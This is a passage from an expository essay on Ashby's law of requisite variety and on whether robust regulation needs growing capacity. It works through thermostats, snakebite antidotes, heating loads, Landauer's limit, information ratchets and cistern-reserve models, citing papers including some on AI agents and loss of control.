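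The constraint Ashby studied most closely is repetition. A cough removes dust repeatedly over a lifetime, and a lifeboat goes out as often as people need it. He struggled to think of a regulation that acts only once. His best example was an observatory preparing for a supernova, which was unlikely to happen twice in the director's lifetime.

Ashby's main example was the thermostatically controlled water-bath. Suppose it is disturbed 400 times a year, each time by a draught, a patch of sunshine or a cold object dipped into the water. If these can come in any order, there are 3⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences of disturbances, a number with 191 digits, and full regulation needs at least as many sequences of responses. Nobody could build a device with a separate entry for each sequence, but a machine with only three rules, one for each kind of disturbance, responds correctly to all of them. He noted that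 whoever builds such a machine gets "regulation of indefinite length" without doing anything more.

The machine still satisfies the law, because its responses over the year have a variety of 3⁴⁰⁰, or 634 bits. That variety comes from its input, at 1.6 bits per disturbance, and the builder has to supply only the three rules. If 800 disturbances occur instead of 400, the number of possible sequences of disturbances is squared, but the machine needs no new rules. A regulator therefore doesn't need to grow merely because it runs for longer or its history becomes more complicated.

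This works only if the machine has a rule for every kind of disturbance it meets. A fourth kind may require a fourth rule. The machine must also finish dealing with one disturbance before the next arrives, or have responses that work in combination.

Ashby also pointed out that what counts as good over a long period does not follow from what counts as good each time. Winning on one of three lottery tickets is a good result overall, but being acquitted at one of three murder trials is not. If each disturbance threatens death, every response must succeed. A regulator that succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time gets through 400 such disturbances with a probability of 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or 67 per cent, and through 4,000 with a probability of less than 2 per cent. So a regulator with a constant rate of failure will eventually fail. To last longer it needs to be more reliable, which is not the same as having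 more kinds of response. For example, a regulator that fails because a switch sticks needs a better switch.

### Shells, boots and the extended law

Buffering also lets a regulator stay small. Ashby's tortoise does not have to identify its attacker, and its shell does not need a new response to each new kind of bite. Tree bark, a seal's blubber and the human skull work the same way.

The extended law that Heylighen took over from the cyberneticist Arvid Aulin makes it easier to compare buffering with other defences. *Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* gives it as

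H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(A) + H(A|D) − B.

This is Ashby's inequality with buffering, except that A stands for the regulator's actions, H(A|D) for its uncertainty about which action fits a disturbance, and B for buffering. There are four ways to lower the minimum it sets.

Heylighen's examples include an explorer in the Amazon who may meet snakes. Suppose that there are eight equally common species, or 3 bits, and that each bite needs a different antidote. The minimum, in bits, then depends on what the explorer does:

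| Change | H(D) | H(A) | H(A∣D) | B | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Eight antidotes, without knowing which snake it was | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Eight antidotes and a guide who recognises snakes | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Boots that no fang can get through | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Staying at home in an armchair | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The antidotes are useless until someone can match them to the bites, so knowledge and actions have to improve together. An explorer who wears boots or stays at home needs neither the antidotes nor the knowledge of which one to use. The growth view assumes that better regulation comes from more actions, but actions are only one of the four terms.

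But buffering cannot always replace active regulation. As Heylighen and Joslyn explain in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Buffering, feedback, feedforward*, a buffer evens out fluctuations but cannot hold a system away from its natural equilibrium. If the temperature outside averages 5 °C, thick walls can keep an unheated room at a steady 5 °C, but only a heater can bring it to 20 °C. Similarly, a reservoir evens out the supply of water but provides none where it never rains. Buffering therefore reduces the variety of responses that a warm-blooded animal needs, but the animal still has to produce heat.

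### A bacterium with two actions

The popular strong form of the law, that a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances, fails for the two-action bacterium that Principia Cybernetica Web describes. Researchers have measured how little information a real bacterium uses. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in straight runs, separated by tumbles that turn it in a random direction. It finds food by changing how often it tumbles as nutrient concentration rises or falls. *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited* (2021) derives the maximum speed at which a cell could climb a nutrient gradient at a given information rate, and compares it with the speed of real cells. According to *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (2024), a cell in a centimetre-long gradient gets only about 0.01 bits per second and climbs at close to the maximum speed this allows.

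*Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* also reports that the cell picks up far less information than physics would allow, so it probably climbs much more slowly than it could. A microscopic swimmer with better sensing might reach the food first, which is the kind of advantage Heylighen's trade-off point takes into account. The bacterium's small capacity is therefore enough for finding food but not for finding it as fast as possible.

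Random movement can replace information because the bacterium can keep trying. Ashby called this method "hunt and stick", a name he preferred to "trial and error". A golfer looking for a lost ball can wander at random and stop when he finds it. Flypaper works similarly, since flies wander until they land on it. Such a regulator needs only 1 bit of information, whether the present state is good or bad.

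Suppose that one of 100 places is good. A searcher who knows which one it is needs about 6.6 bits (log₂ 100) and goes straight there. A searcher who tries places at random, without remembering earlier tries, needs 100 tries on average. Extra time can make up for missing information if mistakes do no lasting harm. But if one of the other 99 places is deadly, the random searcher has a 50% chance of reaching it before the good one. Heylighen and Joslyn wrote that the bacterium escapes "all dangers" through its blind movements, but this is true only of dangers that leave it time to move away.

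The strong form remains common. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* states it for active controllers and concludes that systems will be viable if they are more complex than their environment. *E. coli* is viable without meeting this condition, since it copes with complex surroundings using two actions. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), which applies cybernetics to AI agents, gives the law without a buffering term, as V(E′) ≥ V(E) − V(R). Here V(E) is the variety of the environment, V(R) is the variety of the regulator, and V(E′) is the variety that remains in the outcome. The paper infers that a regulator with fewer states than its environment cannot neutralise all disturbances. This is correct if every difference in the environment would otherwise reach the outcome. An AI agent that files documents has an environment with an enormous number of states, but most of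 them don't affect where a document should go.

Heylighen and Joslyn's advice to maximise a system's internal variety is also hard to reconcile with a bacterium that copes with two actions. *Develop AI Agents for System Engineering in Factorio* (2025), which proposes a factory-building video game as a training ground for AI agents, draws the opposite lesson from the law, that a system should reduce its variety when it doesn't need it because variety takes a lot of resources to maintain. The paper also notes that efficiency and flexibility tend to trade off against each other, so a system that sheds its spare responses will be less ready for a surprise.

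### Waiting for an error

A thermostat does better than a random searcher because it corrects in the right direction, and it can do this without information about the cause. A draught and an open door both make the air colder, and turning on the heater counteracts both. Ashby gave a similar example from the body. A long shortage of oxygen leads to an increase in red blood cells, which carry oxygen, whether the shortage comes from heart disease or from living at high altitude.

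A fixed regulator can deal with kinds of disturbance its maker never thought of. If someone installs a rack of computers in a heated room, the computers warm the air and the thermostat turns the heater on less often, even if computers of that type did not exist when the thermostat was made. The thermostat needs no rule for computers because they affect the temperature, the one quantity it measures.

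The alternative is feedforward, which means acting on a disturbance before it affects the essential variables. With a sensor outside the room, a thermostat could start heating before a cold spell cools the room. But as Principia Cybernetica Web points out, it might do so just as someone in the room turned on an oven. To avoid such mistakes, a regulator that relies on feedforward alone would need information about ovens, guests, sunshine and everything else that affects the temperature. Its remaining errors can also accumulate, as when a navigator corrects for the forecast wind but never checks the ship's position. Feedback corrects errors whatever their source, so a regulator that uses it can manage with far less knowledge.

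The drawback of an error-controlled regulator is that it has to let small errors occur. Ashby showed that the better it keeps the essential variable constant, the less information it receives about disturbances. In practice this may not matter, since most deviations start small. A sensitive thermostat can turn on the heating after a drop of a tenth of a degree.

Whether a fixed regulator is enough depends on how fast the deviation grows. Suppose a room starts at 20 °C and must not fall below 19 °C. If the thermostat takes up to a minute to detect a drop and the heater takes another five minutes to have an effect, the room can cool for six minutes. If the heater is powerful enough, the regulator therefore succeeds when the temperature falls by no more than 1/6 of a degree per minute, whether the fall has three possible causes or three thousand. If the temperature falls by half a degree per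 minute, the regulator fails even if there is only one possible cause.

A regulator must anticipate faster dangers. A mouse has to reach its hole before the cat's claws strike, and someone who sees a gun pointed at them should act before it fires. Ashby noted that faster communication can also help. Primitive nerve fibres developed sheaths that speed signals to the brain, and a merchant who learns by cable that a perishable cargo is on its way can prepare before the ship docks.

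Feedback also protects only the variable the regulator measures, and only in the directions in which the regulator can act. If the computers give off more heat than the room can lose, the thermostat turns the heater off, but the room still overheats because the thermostat can't cool it. If smoke drifts in from next door, the temperature may stay at 20 °C while the occupants choke. They need a smoke alarm as well, and perhaps a fan. An open-ended list of disturbances doesn't by itself require an ever larger regulator, but each new essential variable usually requires at least one more sensor.

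### Removing disturbances at their source

Disturbances can also be reduced, which lowers the H(D) term in the extended law. Heylighen advised avoiding places with many dangers, since someone in an armchair is less likely to die than someone trekking through a rain forest. Stafford Beer, a British theorist who applied cybernetics to management, discussed the same remedy for whole societies in *Designing Freedom*. According to the summary in shiftN's *Systems Library*, people can either shield themselves from the complexity of their environment or increase their power to deal with it. Beer accepted that reducing variety is one way to satisfy the law, but he thought society had come to rely on it by default, at the expense of individual freedom.

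Supporters of the growth view can therefore reply that a regulator may stay the same size only because someone has brought more of the world under control. In that case, the growth has happened outside the regulator and won't be included in a count of the regulator's responses.

For example, a water company might draw its supply from a valley with six possible sources of pollution, each active or inactive on any given day. There are 2⁶ = 64 combinations, or 6 bits. The company's treatment plant has two processes that can be turned on or off, which give 2 bits, and each treats pollution from one source. The company could add four more processes. Instead, it buys the valley and closes the four farms and workshops whose pollution the plant cannot treat. This leaves 2 bits of disturbance, which the existing plant can handle. But the company now has to patrol the valley and decide what people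 may do there, and it may face new disturbances, such as trespassers and lawsuits.

Whether the regulator has grown depends on where we draw its boundary. The treatment plant has stayed the same, but the company as a whole has added fences, guards and leases to its responses. Ashby noted that in very large systems, one can often draw the line between the source of disturbance and the thing disturbed in several equally reasonable ways. The law holds for each of them, so we cannot use it to choose a boundary. Someone worried about the company's power would choose the wider one. The example also illustrates Beer's complaint, since the disturbances that the company removed were other people's choices about how to use their land.

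Disturbances can also become fewer without any such gain in control. Suppose the water-bath stands beside a window, where draughts, sunshine and cold objects all affect it, and a technician moves it to an inner room without draughts or sunshine. Only cold objects still disturb it, so one rule is enough. The move changes only what the bath is exposed to. It gives the technician no more power over the weather and, unlike the water company's change, takes no choices away from other people.

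Moving to an easier environment is not always an option. The bath works equally well in the inner room, but the company has to supply its town from that valley, and an explorer who stays in an armchair to avoid snakes is no longer exploring. If the task is to stay on target in every kind of environment, moving to an easier one does not count as success. The regulator then has to rely on buffering, feedback or regularities in the disturbances. Where these are not enough, it needs more responses or more control over the sources of disturbance.

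## Whether more responses need more energy, force and material

When buffering, feedback and regularities in the disturbances are not enough, a regulator needs a larger repertoire of responses. On the growth view, it also needs more physical means. Ashby's law does not establish this, because it leaves out physical means. Ashby even held that it makes no difference to cybernetics whether a machine obeys the ordinary laws of physics. Later restatements are just as abstract. *Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence* (Cody, Shadab and colleagues, 2022) states the law entirely in entropies. Any link to physical resources must therefore come from physics, or from facts about how people and nature build regulators.

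### Capacity as power, speed and reach

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo, Müller and Snell connect the law with physical resources because they use "requisite variety" for any capacity that a system needs to deal with disturbances. They treat sufficient magnitude of action as part of what Ashby's law requires, and say that a system must be able to handle at least the "size" and "frequency" of disturbances. Their heater that cannot warm a room in a blizzard is too weak for the size of the disturbance. A thermostat that measures the temperature once a year cannot respond often enough, even with a powerful heater.

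They describe several other shortages in the same way. A firefighter's hose may not stretch from the hydrant to the burning building. A political party may have excellent campaign material but no money for advertising slots. An army may have enough guns, but in the wrong places. A missile defence may be able to shoot down any single missile but fail against a thousand at once.

Some of these are shortages of variety in Ashby's sense. A thermostat that takes one yes-or-no reading a year has a channel capacity of one bit a year. An army that cannot move its guns in time has lost some of its possible responses. So has a heater whose owner has capped its power to save fuel, because the settings above the cap are columns that R never plays. Chin and his co-authors count the same way, since they apply the law to effective variety.

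The number of interceptors a missile defence needs depends on the size of the largest possible attack, not on how many different attacks are possible. Suppose an enemy is certain to launch exactly 1,000 identical missiles. The attack has no variety, so the defender needs only one rule, to fire at each missile, but it also needs 1,000 interceptors. If the enemy might launch any number from 1 to 1,000, the variety rises to about 10 bits, and the defender still needs 1,000 interceptors.

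A hose that is too short appears in Ashby's table as a row with no acceptable outcome. But the inequality depends only on the numbers of rows, columns and repeats, so it cannot show whether such a row exists. The broad use of "variety" gives a sensible list of what control requires, but Ashby's proof supports only the items that concern distinct, matched responses.

### Heating a house

Suppose a house loses 200 watts for every degree it is warmer than the air outside, and the occupants keep it at 21 °C. When it is −10 °C outside, the heater must supply 31 × 200 watts, or 6.2 kilowatts. At −30 °C it must supply 51 × 200 watts, or 10.2 kilowatts. The thermostat needs only two settings, on and off, in both cases. A 12-kilowatt heater would be on 52 per cent of the time at −10 °C and 85 per cent at −30 °C.

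A 2-kilowatt heater can keep the house at most 10 degrees warmer than the outside air, so when it is −10 °C outside, the house gets no warmer than 0 °C. Replacing the switch with a dial that has a hundred settings between 0 and 2 kilowatts would raise the variety of responses from 1 bit to 6.6 bits, but it would not make the house any warmer.

A house in more varied weather can even need less heat. Suppose one house stands where it is always −30 °C. The weather has no variety, so a heater running constantly at 10.2 kilowatts is enough, and it needs no thermostat. Around a second house, the outdoor temperature takes sixteen equally likely values, from 13 to 20.5 °C in steps of half a degree. This weather has 4 bits of variety, but the house never needs more than 8 × 200 = 1,600 watts, less than a sixth of what the first house needs.

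Power and variety rise together if the size of each step stays fixed. A heater adjustable in half-kilowatt steps has 13 settings if its maximum is 6 kilowatts and 25 if its maximum is 12, so doubling the power adds almost one bit of variety. But halving the steps also gives the 6-kilowatt heater 25 settings.

Even a regulator with a fixed set of rules needs a continuing supply of energy. Ashby's water-bath could handle any number of disturbances with only three rules. If the bath holds 10 litres and each disturbance cools it by one degree, the heater has to put back about 42 kilojoules each time, or 4.7 kilowatt-hours over 400 disturbances a year. Another 400 disturbances the next year would take the same amount, so the yearly supply does not need to grow.

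### When a regulator is too weak to recover

A house with a weak heater stops cooling at some point, because it loses heat more slowly as it gets closer to the outdoor temperature. Other systems move away from their target faster the further they have already gone. One example is a tank of chemicals whose reaction speeds up, and gives off more heat, as the tank gets hotter. If such a regulator lacks force, the deviation grows without settling. The simplest equation for this is

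dx/dt = ax + u + w.

Here *x* is the deviation from the target, *a* is the rate at which a deviation grows on its own, *u* is the regulator's action and *w* is the disturbance. The action can be at most U in either direction, and the disturbance at most W. Suppose the tank is too hot, so *x* is positive.

1. The most the regulator can do is cool at full strength, which makes *u* equal to −U.
2. The worst disturbance heats the tank at full strength, which makes *w* equal to W.
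3. The deviation then changes at the rate ax − U + W.
4. It shrinks only if ax is less than U − W.

The same reasoning works when the tank is too cold, so the regulator can be sure of recovering only while

|x| < (U − W)/a.

Suppose *a* is 0.1 per minute, and cooling can change the temperature by up to 2 degrees per minute and disturbances by up to 0.5 degrees per minute. The limit is (2 − 0.5)/0.1 = 15 degrees. At 14 degrees above the target, the regulator can still bring the tank back. At 16 degrees, under the worst disturbance, the deviation grows to about 17.7 degrees after ten minutes and 22.4 after twenty, even with full cooling and a perfect sensor. If disturbances can change the temperature as fast as the cooling can, the limit falls to zero, and the regulator cannot guarantee recovery from any deviation.

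The regulator can reach this limit with two actions, full cooling and full heating. Adding a thousand settings in between would make the control smoother but would not change the limit. Doubling U to 4 degrees per minute raises it to 35 degrees. The data-rate theorem sets a separate minimum information rate, here slightly more than one bit every seven minutes, which stronger cooling does not lower.

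But force and speed can partly replace each other. If the tank is 5 degrees too hot and the worst disturbance acts on it with no response from the regulator, the deviation reaches 15 degrees after 6.9 minutes and 35 degrees after 13.9 minutes. A regulator with twice the force therefore has twice as long to detect the problem, and one that detects it sooner needs less force. A better sensor may be cheaper than a larger cooler, but no sensor helps if U is smaller than W.

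### What a repertoire takes up

The material that a larger repertoire needs depends on how the regulator stores its responses. Consider a repertoire of 1,024 responses, or 10 bits:

| How the regulator holds 1,024 responses | What it needs | What one more bit adds |
|---|---|---|
| A separate antidote for each of 1,024 poisons | 1,024 vials | 1,024 vials |
| Combinations of two-way switches | 10 switches | 1 switch |
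| Positions of a single valve | 1 valve | finer adjustment of the same valve |

The growth view is strongest in the first row, where each added bit doubles the stock. Many organisations are partly like this. A garage that repairs fifty models of car has to keep parts for each, and parts take up space and go out of date. For a regulator of this kind, variety does take a lot of resources to maintain, as claimed in the paper on factory-building games. This is much less true of the valve, whose thousandth position needs no more upkeep than its first.

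Computer programs can resemble any of the rows. A heating program that looks up each response in a table is like the stock of antidotes, and one that calculates the response from a formula is like the valve.

### The least energy that a bit can cost

Information does have one unavoidable physical cost. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit takes a minimum amount of energy. A memory cell that might hold 0 or 1 has two possible states, and resetting it to 0 leaves only one. This reduces the cell's entropy, and by the second law of thermodynamics the entropy of the surroundings has to rise by at least as much, which happens when the cell gives off heat. The minimum is *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.693. At 21 °C, which is 294 kelvins, this is

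1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 294 × 0.693 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

A regulator with a finite memory eventually has to overwrite old readings, which takes energy. If it faces twice as many equally likely kinds of disturbance, it has to register one more bit each time and eventually erase it. In this sense, more variety needs more energy.

But this minimum is extremely small. Multiplying the kinds of disturbance by a million adds 20 bits to each reading, and erasing those bits takes at least 6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. A thermostat that takes one yes-or-no reading a minute uses at least 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules a year to erase its readings. Each reading controls up to 600,000 joules from a 10-kilowatt heater, about 2 × 10²⁶ times the minimum energy needed to erase that reading.

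At Landauer's limit, one watt could erase about 3.6 × 10²⁰ bits a second. Real electronic devices use far more energy than this minimum, and a regulator that needs a large model may need a great deal of electricity to run it. But the amount depends on the hardware, and engineers can reduce it without making the model smaller.

Ashby's law gives a figure in joules only when the uncertain states are physical states that exchange heat with their surroundings. Girolami and colleagues cite a result that the law is "essentially a formulation of the second law of thermodynamics", and Ashby's inequality does limit entropy in the same way. But the inequality also holds for a game played with letters on paper, which has no temperature, so the law alone does not imply that all regulation requires energy.

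### Memory that matches its surroundings

Boyd, Mandal and Crutchfield (2016), in *Leveraging Environmental Correlations*, developed what they call a thermodynamics of requisite variety. They studied an imaginary device called an information ratchet. It moves along a tape of 0s and 1s, interacts with each symbol once and may change it. Meanwhile it takes heat from its surroundings and turns it into work, such as lifting a weight. The second law forbids this unless something else becomes more disordered, and in this case it is the tape. For a ratchet with a finite memory, the average work per symbol is at most

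*kT* ln 2 × (h′ − h),

where *h* is the uncertainty about each symbol on the incoming tape, given all the symbols before it, and *h*′ is the same for the outgoing tape.

Suppose the incoming tape reads 010101 and so on. Half of its symbols are 0 and half are 1, so they look random taken one at a time, but each is completely predictable from the one before, so *h* is zero. Boyd and colleagues showed that the work of a ratchet without memory depends only on how often each symbol occurs, so such a ratchet gains nothing from this tape. A ratchet whose memory keeps in step with the alternation can gain work from it. They also proved that if a tape has only two kinds of symbol and each is independent of the others, no ratchet with finite memory gains more than the best one without memory.

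Boyd and colleagues sum this up as "memory leverages memory". The result supports matching a ratchet's memory to its tape rather than always adding more, because the ratchet needs enough memory for the regularities there. If the tape has no regularities, more memory does not let the ratchet extract more work.

One theoretical device, a ratchet, does benefit from unlimited memory. On a tape consisting only of 1s, the formula allows up to 0.69 *kT* of work per symbol, but the best ratchet with finite memory gets only about 0.37 *kT*. A ratchet with infinitely many internal states gets 0.74 *kT*, which is more than the formula allows. This does not break the second law, because the growing uncertainty in the ratchet's own state offsets the extra work. No real device has infinite memory.

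These results concern collecting energy, whereas a regulator keeps something steady. The amounts of energy are also around 10⁻²¹ joules per symbol, which may matter to molecular machines in a cell but not to a house or a company. The results therefore do not show that a regulator facing more varied conditions needs noticeably more fuel.

One bit can yield more energy if it describes many things at once. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* illustrates this with the Szilárd engine, a cylinder that contains a single atom on one side of a partition. Someone who knows which side the atom is on can push in the piston on the empty side without doing work, remove the partition and let the atom push the piston back, which yields *kT* ln 2 of work. If 1,000 cylinders all have their atoms on the same side, one bit is enough to get this much work from each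 of them, whereas the same total takes 1,000 bits if the atoms are placed independently.

### Many small responses or one large one

A regulator's actions also differ in how many of its parts they involve. Norman and Bar-Yam (2016) apply Ashby's law to armies in *Special Operations Forces* and give the example of muscles. A single muscle fibre produces too little force to move a limb, so many have to contract together, and while they do, they cannot do different things. A regulator with a fixed set of parts therefore cannot maximise both the number of different responses it can make and their size.

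Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2022) formalize this trade-off in *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity*. They describe a system as a set of equal-sized parts, and treat a stronger part as several equal parts that always act alike. For each part, they list the conditions it must respond to differently. The system matches its environment if the state of each part shows which of its conditions holds.

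They then measure complexity in bits at each scale, where scale means roughly the number of parts that act together. The complexity at scale 1 is the joint entropy of all the parts. To find it at scale 2, we divide the parts into two groups and measure how much information the groups share. For each further scale, we split one of the groups again and measure what its two halves share. They proved two results:

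1. A system that matches its environment has at least as much complexity as the environment at every scale, provided that we divide both in the same way.
2. The complexities at all scales add up to the sum of the entropies of the individual parts.

The first follows because each group of parts determines its own group of conditions, so two groups of parts must share at least as much information as their groups of conditions do. The second follows because the entropies of two groups add up to their joint entropy plus the information they share. Each split therefore adds the information shared between the two new groups to the total, until every part is separate.

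Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam's simplest example has two rooms, each with a thermostat. If the rooms need heat independently, and each needs it half the time, the complexity is 2 bits at scale 1 and zero at scale 2. A single switch for both heaters cannot match this. If the rooms always need heat at the same time, the complexity is 1 bit at each scale, and the single switch is enough. The total across both scales is 2 bits in either case.

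The link with force is easier to see with eight workers, each of whom can push left or right with one unit of force:

| Teams | Independent choices | Force behind each choice | Bits × force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight teams of one | 8 bits | 1 unit | 8 |
| Four teams of two | 4 bits | 2 units | 8 |
| Two teams of four | 2 bits | 4 units | 8 |
| One team of eight | 1 bit | 8 units | 8 |

Regrouping does not avoid the trade-off. Suppose a foreman tosses a coin each morning. On heads, all eight workers push together in one direction chosen at random, and on tails each chooses separately. The joint entropy is about 5.5 bits instead of 8, and the other 2.5 bits appear at larger scales.

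The clearest formal link between variety and physical means appears when several tasks must be handled independently. If three crates each need four units of force, one per worker, and each may have to go left or right independently of the others, the job takes 3 × 4 = 12 workers. A fourth crate raises the number to 16. Similarly, Norman and Bar-Yam point out that muscles cannot fight a bacterium and immune cells cannot catch a ball, so the body maintains both systems, and both use food.

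The link between more responses and more workers assumes that the workers cannot become stronger or more versatile, that the crates have no wheels or similar shortcut, and that all the crates must move at the same time. If the crates can be moved one at a time, four workers can move three crates or three hundred. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam's condition is necessary but not sufficient, since twelve workers can still push the crates the wrong way.

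### When varied conditions need more resources

The theorems about force and scale do not count kinds of disturbance. A greater variety of conditions therefore implies a need for more physical means only if one of the following is also true:

- Some new disturbance is larger than any before, or pushes in a direction that the existing equipment cannot oppose.
- More disturbances have to be dealt with at the same time.
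- Each new response needs its own stock or machine.

The house shows the difference between larger disturbances and more kinds of disturbance. If its climate changes from a range of −10 to 21 °C to one of −30 to 35 °C, it needs 10.2 kilowatts of heating instead of 6.2, and 2.8 kilowatts of cooling where it needed none before. Now suppose the range stays the same, but the house can lose heat for fifty new reasons, such as a stuck window or a missing roof tile. If only one of these happens at a time, and none adds more than a kilowatt of heat loss, one extra kilowatt of heating covers all fifty. Better insulation might remove the need for that extra kilowatt.

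For an office, the second condition is often the important one. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* gives the example of a company that can easily answer one freedom-of-information request but misses the legal deadline when a thousand arrive at once. The company needs more staff or computers, even if all the requests are of the same kind.

People who expect a system to work under "all sorts of conditions" usually have some severe ones in mind. For example, a hospital that must keep operating during a power cut needs a generator. So the view that robust regulation demands growing capacity is often right that robustness takes physical resources. But the need for those resources comes from the size, timing and direction of the disturbances. One generator remains enough for the hospital if the longest power cut and the load on the generator stay the same.

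## Whether the demand on a regulator keeps rising over time

Whether the demand on a regulator rises over time depends on whether disturbances stay within a fixed range and whether the effects of one disturbance end before the next arrives. A hospital's generator, for example, stays adequate only while power cuts get no longer and the load gets no heavier. Those who think robust regulation demands growing capacity doubt that such conditions last.

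### A cistern that fills up every night

Suppose a farmhouse takes its water from a cistern. The household uses 1 cubic metre on six days out of ten and 3 cubic metres on the other four, when it waters the garden. These heavy days come at random. Each night a pump can put back up to 3 cubic metres.

A regulator does not need more capacity over time if, from every acceptable state and for every disturbance that can occur, it has a response that leads back to an acceptable state. If it starts in an acceptable state, it can always stay in one. For example, a household that uses at most 3 cubic metres of water a day can rely on a 4-cubic-metre cistern that a pump refills every night. If the cistern starts full, it will be full again every morning, so it never needs to be larger.

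As with Ashby's water-bath and its three rules, a longer and more varied history makes no extra demand on the cistern.

### Disturbances that have not happened before

This reasoning fails if new kinds of disturbance keep turning up, as the growth view assumes. A regulator then needs more responses the longer it has to last. If each kind of disturbance is half as common as the one before, about ten responses are enough for a thousand disturbances, twenty for a million and thirty for a billion.

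If the frequencies instead fall so slowly that doubling the repertoire only halves the failures, the regulator may need about a thousand responses to survive a thousand disturbances and a million to survive a million. In both cases, the regulator needs more responses the longer it must last, even if the environment never changes, because rare disturbances have more chances to occur. This need grows faster when the frequencies fall more slowly. When rivals produce the disturbances, the frequencies also change.

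### Shocks that add up

The requirement can also rise when there are only two kinds of disturbance, both familiar. Suppose the farmhouse has a weaker pump that delivers 2 cubic metres a night. The cistern now gains 1 cubic metre after a light day and loses 1 after a heavy one. The household uses 1.8 cubic metres a day on average, so the pump can keep up in the long run, but the shortfall from a heavy day carries over to the next. Several heavy days close together can empty the cistern.

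Mathematicians know this problem as the gambler's ruin. A gambler wins 1 unit with probability 0.6, loses 1 with probability 0.4, and has to stop when the money runs out. Suppose first that the cistern starts with 12 cubic metres and can hold any amount. The chance that it ever runs dry comes from a short calculation:

1. Take the quantity (2/3) raised to the power of the current level. When the level rises by 1, this quantity shrinks to 2/3 of its value, and when the level falls by 1, it grows to 3/2 of its value.
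2. On average it does not change, because 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 3/2 = 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.
3. At the start it is (2/3)¹² ≈ 0.008.
4. In the end, either the cistern has run dry, and the quantity is (2/3)⁰ = 1, or the level has risen without limit, and the quantity has shrunk to 0.
5. For the average to stay at 0.008, the chance of running dry must be 0.008, or 0.8 per cent.

A real cistern loses any water it can't hold. If this one holds 12 cubic metres, twelve heavy days in a row will empty it from any level. The chance that a given twelve days are all heavy is 0.4¹², or about 1 in 60,000, so over unlimited time such a run is certain to happen and the cistern will run dry. The same is true of a cistern of any fixed size.

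The average wait, however, rises steeply with size. A full cistern drops by 1 at the first heavy day, which takes 2.5 days on average. For a lower level, call the average time to drop by 1 *h*, and call the same time for the level above *h*′. One day passes, and with probability 0.6 the level has gone up and must come down twice, so

h = 1 + 0.6 × (h′ + h), which gives h = 2.5 + 1.5h′.

The drops therefore take 2.5, 6.25 and 11.9 days on average, and later drops each take about 1.5 times as long as the one before. The total for a cistern of size K averages 15 × (1.5ᴷ − 1) − 5K days.

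| Size of cistern (cubic metres) | Average time until a full cistern runs dry |
|---|---|
| 12 | 1,871 days, or 5 years |
| 20 | 49,764 days, or 136 years |
| 30 | 2.9 million days, or 7,900 years |

A household that accepts a 1 per cent chance of running dry within a century needs about 31 cubic metres of storage. For the same chance over a thousand years, it needs 37. Each tenfold increase in the period adds about 5.7 cubic metres, so the storage needed grows only with the logarithm of the period.

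A similar contrast appears in *Energy-constrained random walk* (2023), which studies a walker that uses one unit of energy per step and refills a store of fixed capacity M whenever it reaches the edge of its territory. The walker eventually runs out of energy in every case, but its lifetime is comparable to M when M is far smaller than the square of the territory's size, and grows on a much longer, stretched-exponential scale when M is far larger.

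### How fast the reserve has to grow

The logarithm depends on the household's light days outnumbering its heavy ones. This table gives the size of cistern whose average time until it runs dry is at least the stated number of days:

| Chance of a light day | 1,000 days | 1 million days | 1 billion days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 11 | 28 | 45 |
| 50 per cent | 32 | 1,000 | 31,623 |
| 40 per cent | 202 | 200,002 | 200,000,002 |

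When the pump exactly matches average use, the cistern size needed grows with the square root of the period. When the pump falls short on average, the size grows in proportion to the period, since the cistern has to hold almost all the missing water from the start. The view that regulation demands growing capacity is right in that last case, but the cause is a supply that is too small. A slightly better pump would reduce the cistern from 200,002 cubic metres to 28.

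To have a chance of never running dry, a household with the 60 per cent pump needs a cistern that grows without limit, but the growth can be slow. Suppose the cistern's capacity is 30 cubic metres for the first 1,000 days, 32 for the next 2,000, 34 for the next 4,000, and so on. The chance of running dry in the first stage is about 1,000 in 2.9 million. Each later stage lasts twice as long as the one before, but the extra 2 cubic metres multiply the average time before the cistern runs dry by 1.5² = 2.25, so the chance of running dry is multiplied by 2/2.25. Over all the stages, the total chance is about 0.3 per cent. After a trillion days the cistern would have a capacity of 88 cubic metres. If the household instead kept all its surplus water, it would have about 200 billion cubic metres by then.

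A steadier supply can take the place of a larger reserve. Dutta (1991), in *Bankruptcy and Expected Utility Maximization*, studied an agent whose wealth varies at random and who can choose both the average gain, *m*, and the variance, *v*. If the agent cares only about surviving and does not discount the future, the best choice has the highest ratio of *m* to *v*, whatever the agent's wealth. The chance of ruin from a reserve *y* is then about e^(−2my/v). The cistern's average gain is 0.2 a day and its variance is 0.96, so the formula gives 0.7 per cent for 12 cubic metres, close to the exact 0.8 per cent. Halving the variance, for example by spreading the watering over more days, would give the same protection with 6 cubic metres.

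Dutta also compared this agent with one that enjoys spending or risk as well as surviving. Both are less likely to be ruined the more they start with, but the chance of ruin falls much faster for the agent that cares only about surviving. Under some further assumptions, the other agent takes more risks as it gets richer, so it uses part of its growing reserve for enjoyment.

### Shocks that grow with the reserve

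A heavy day takes 1 cubic metre from the cistern however much is stored. Other shocks take a share of the stock. A warehouse fire destroys more if the warehouse holds more, and a drought may kill a tenth of a herd of any size.

Lande (1993), in *Risks of Population Extinction from Demographic and Environmental Stochasticity and Random Catastrophes*, worked out what this means for animals. In the model a population grows at a steady average rate until it reaches a ceiling K, and chance pushes it up and down. If chance strikes each animal separately, the bad luck of some offsets the good luck of others, and the average time to extinction rises almost exponentially with the ceiling, like the cistern's. If a bad year affects every animal alike, the time rises only as a power of K. The power is

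c = 2r/V − 1,

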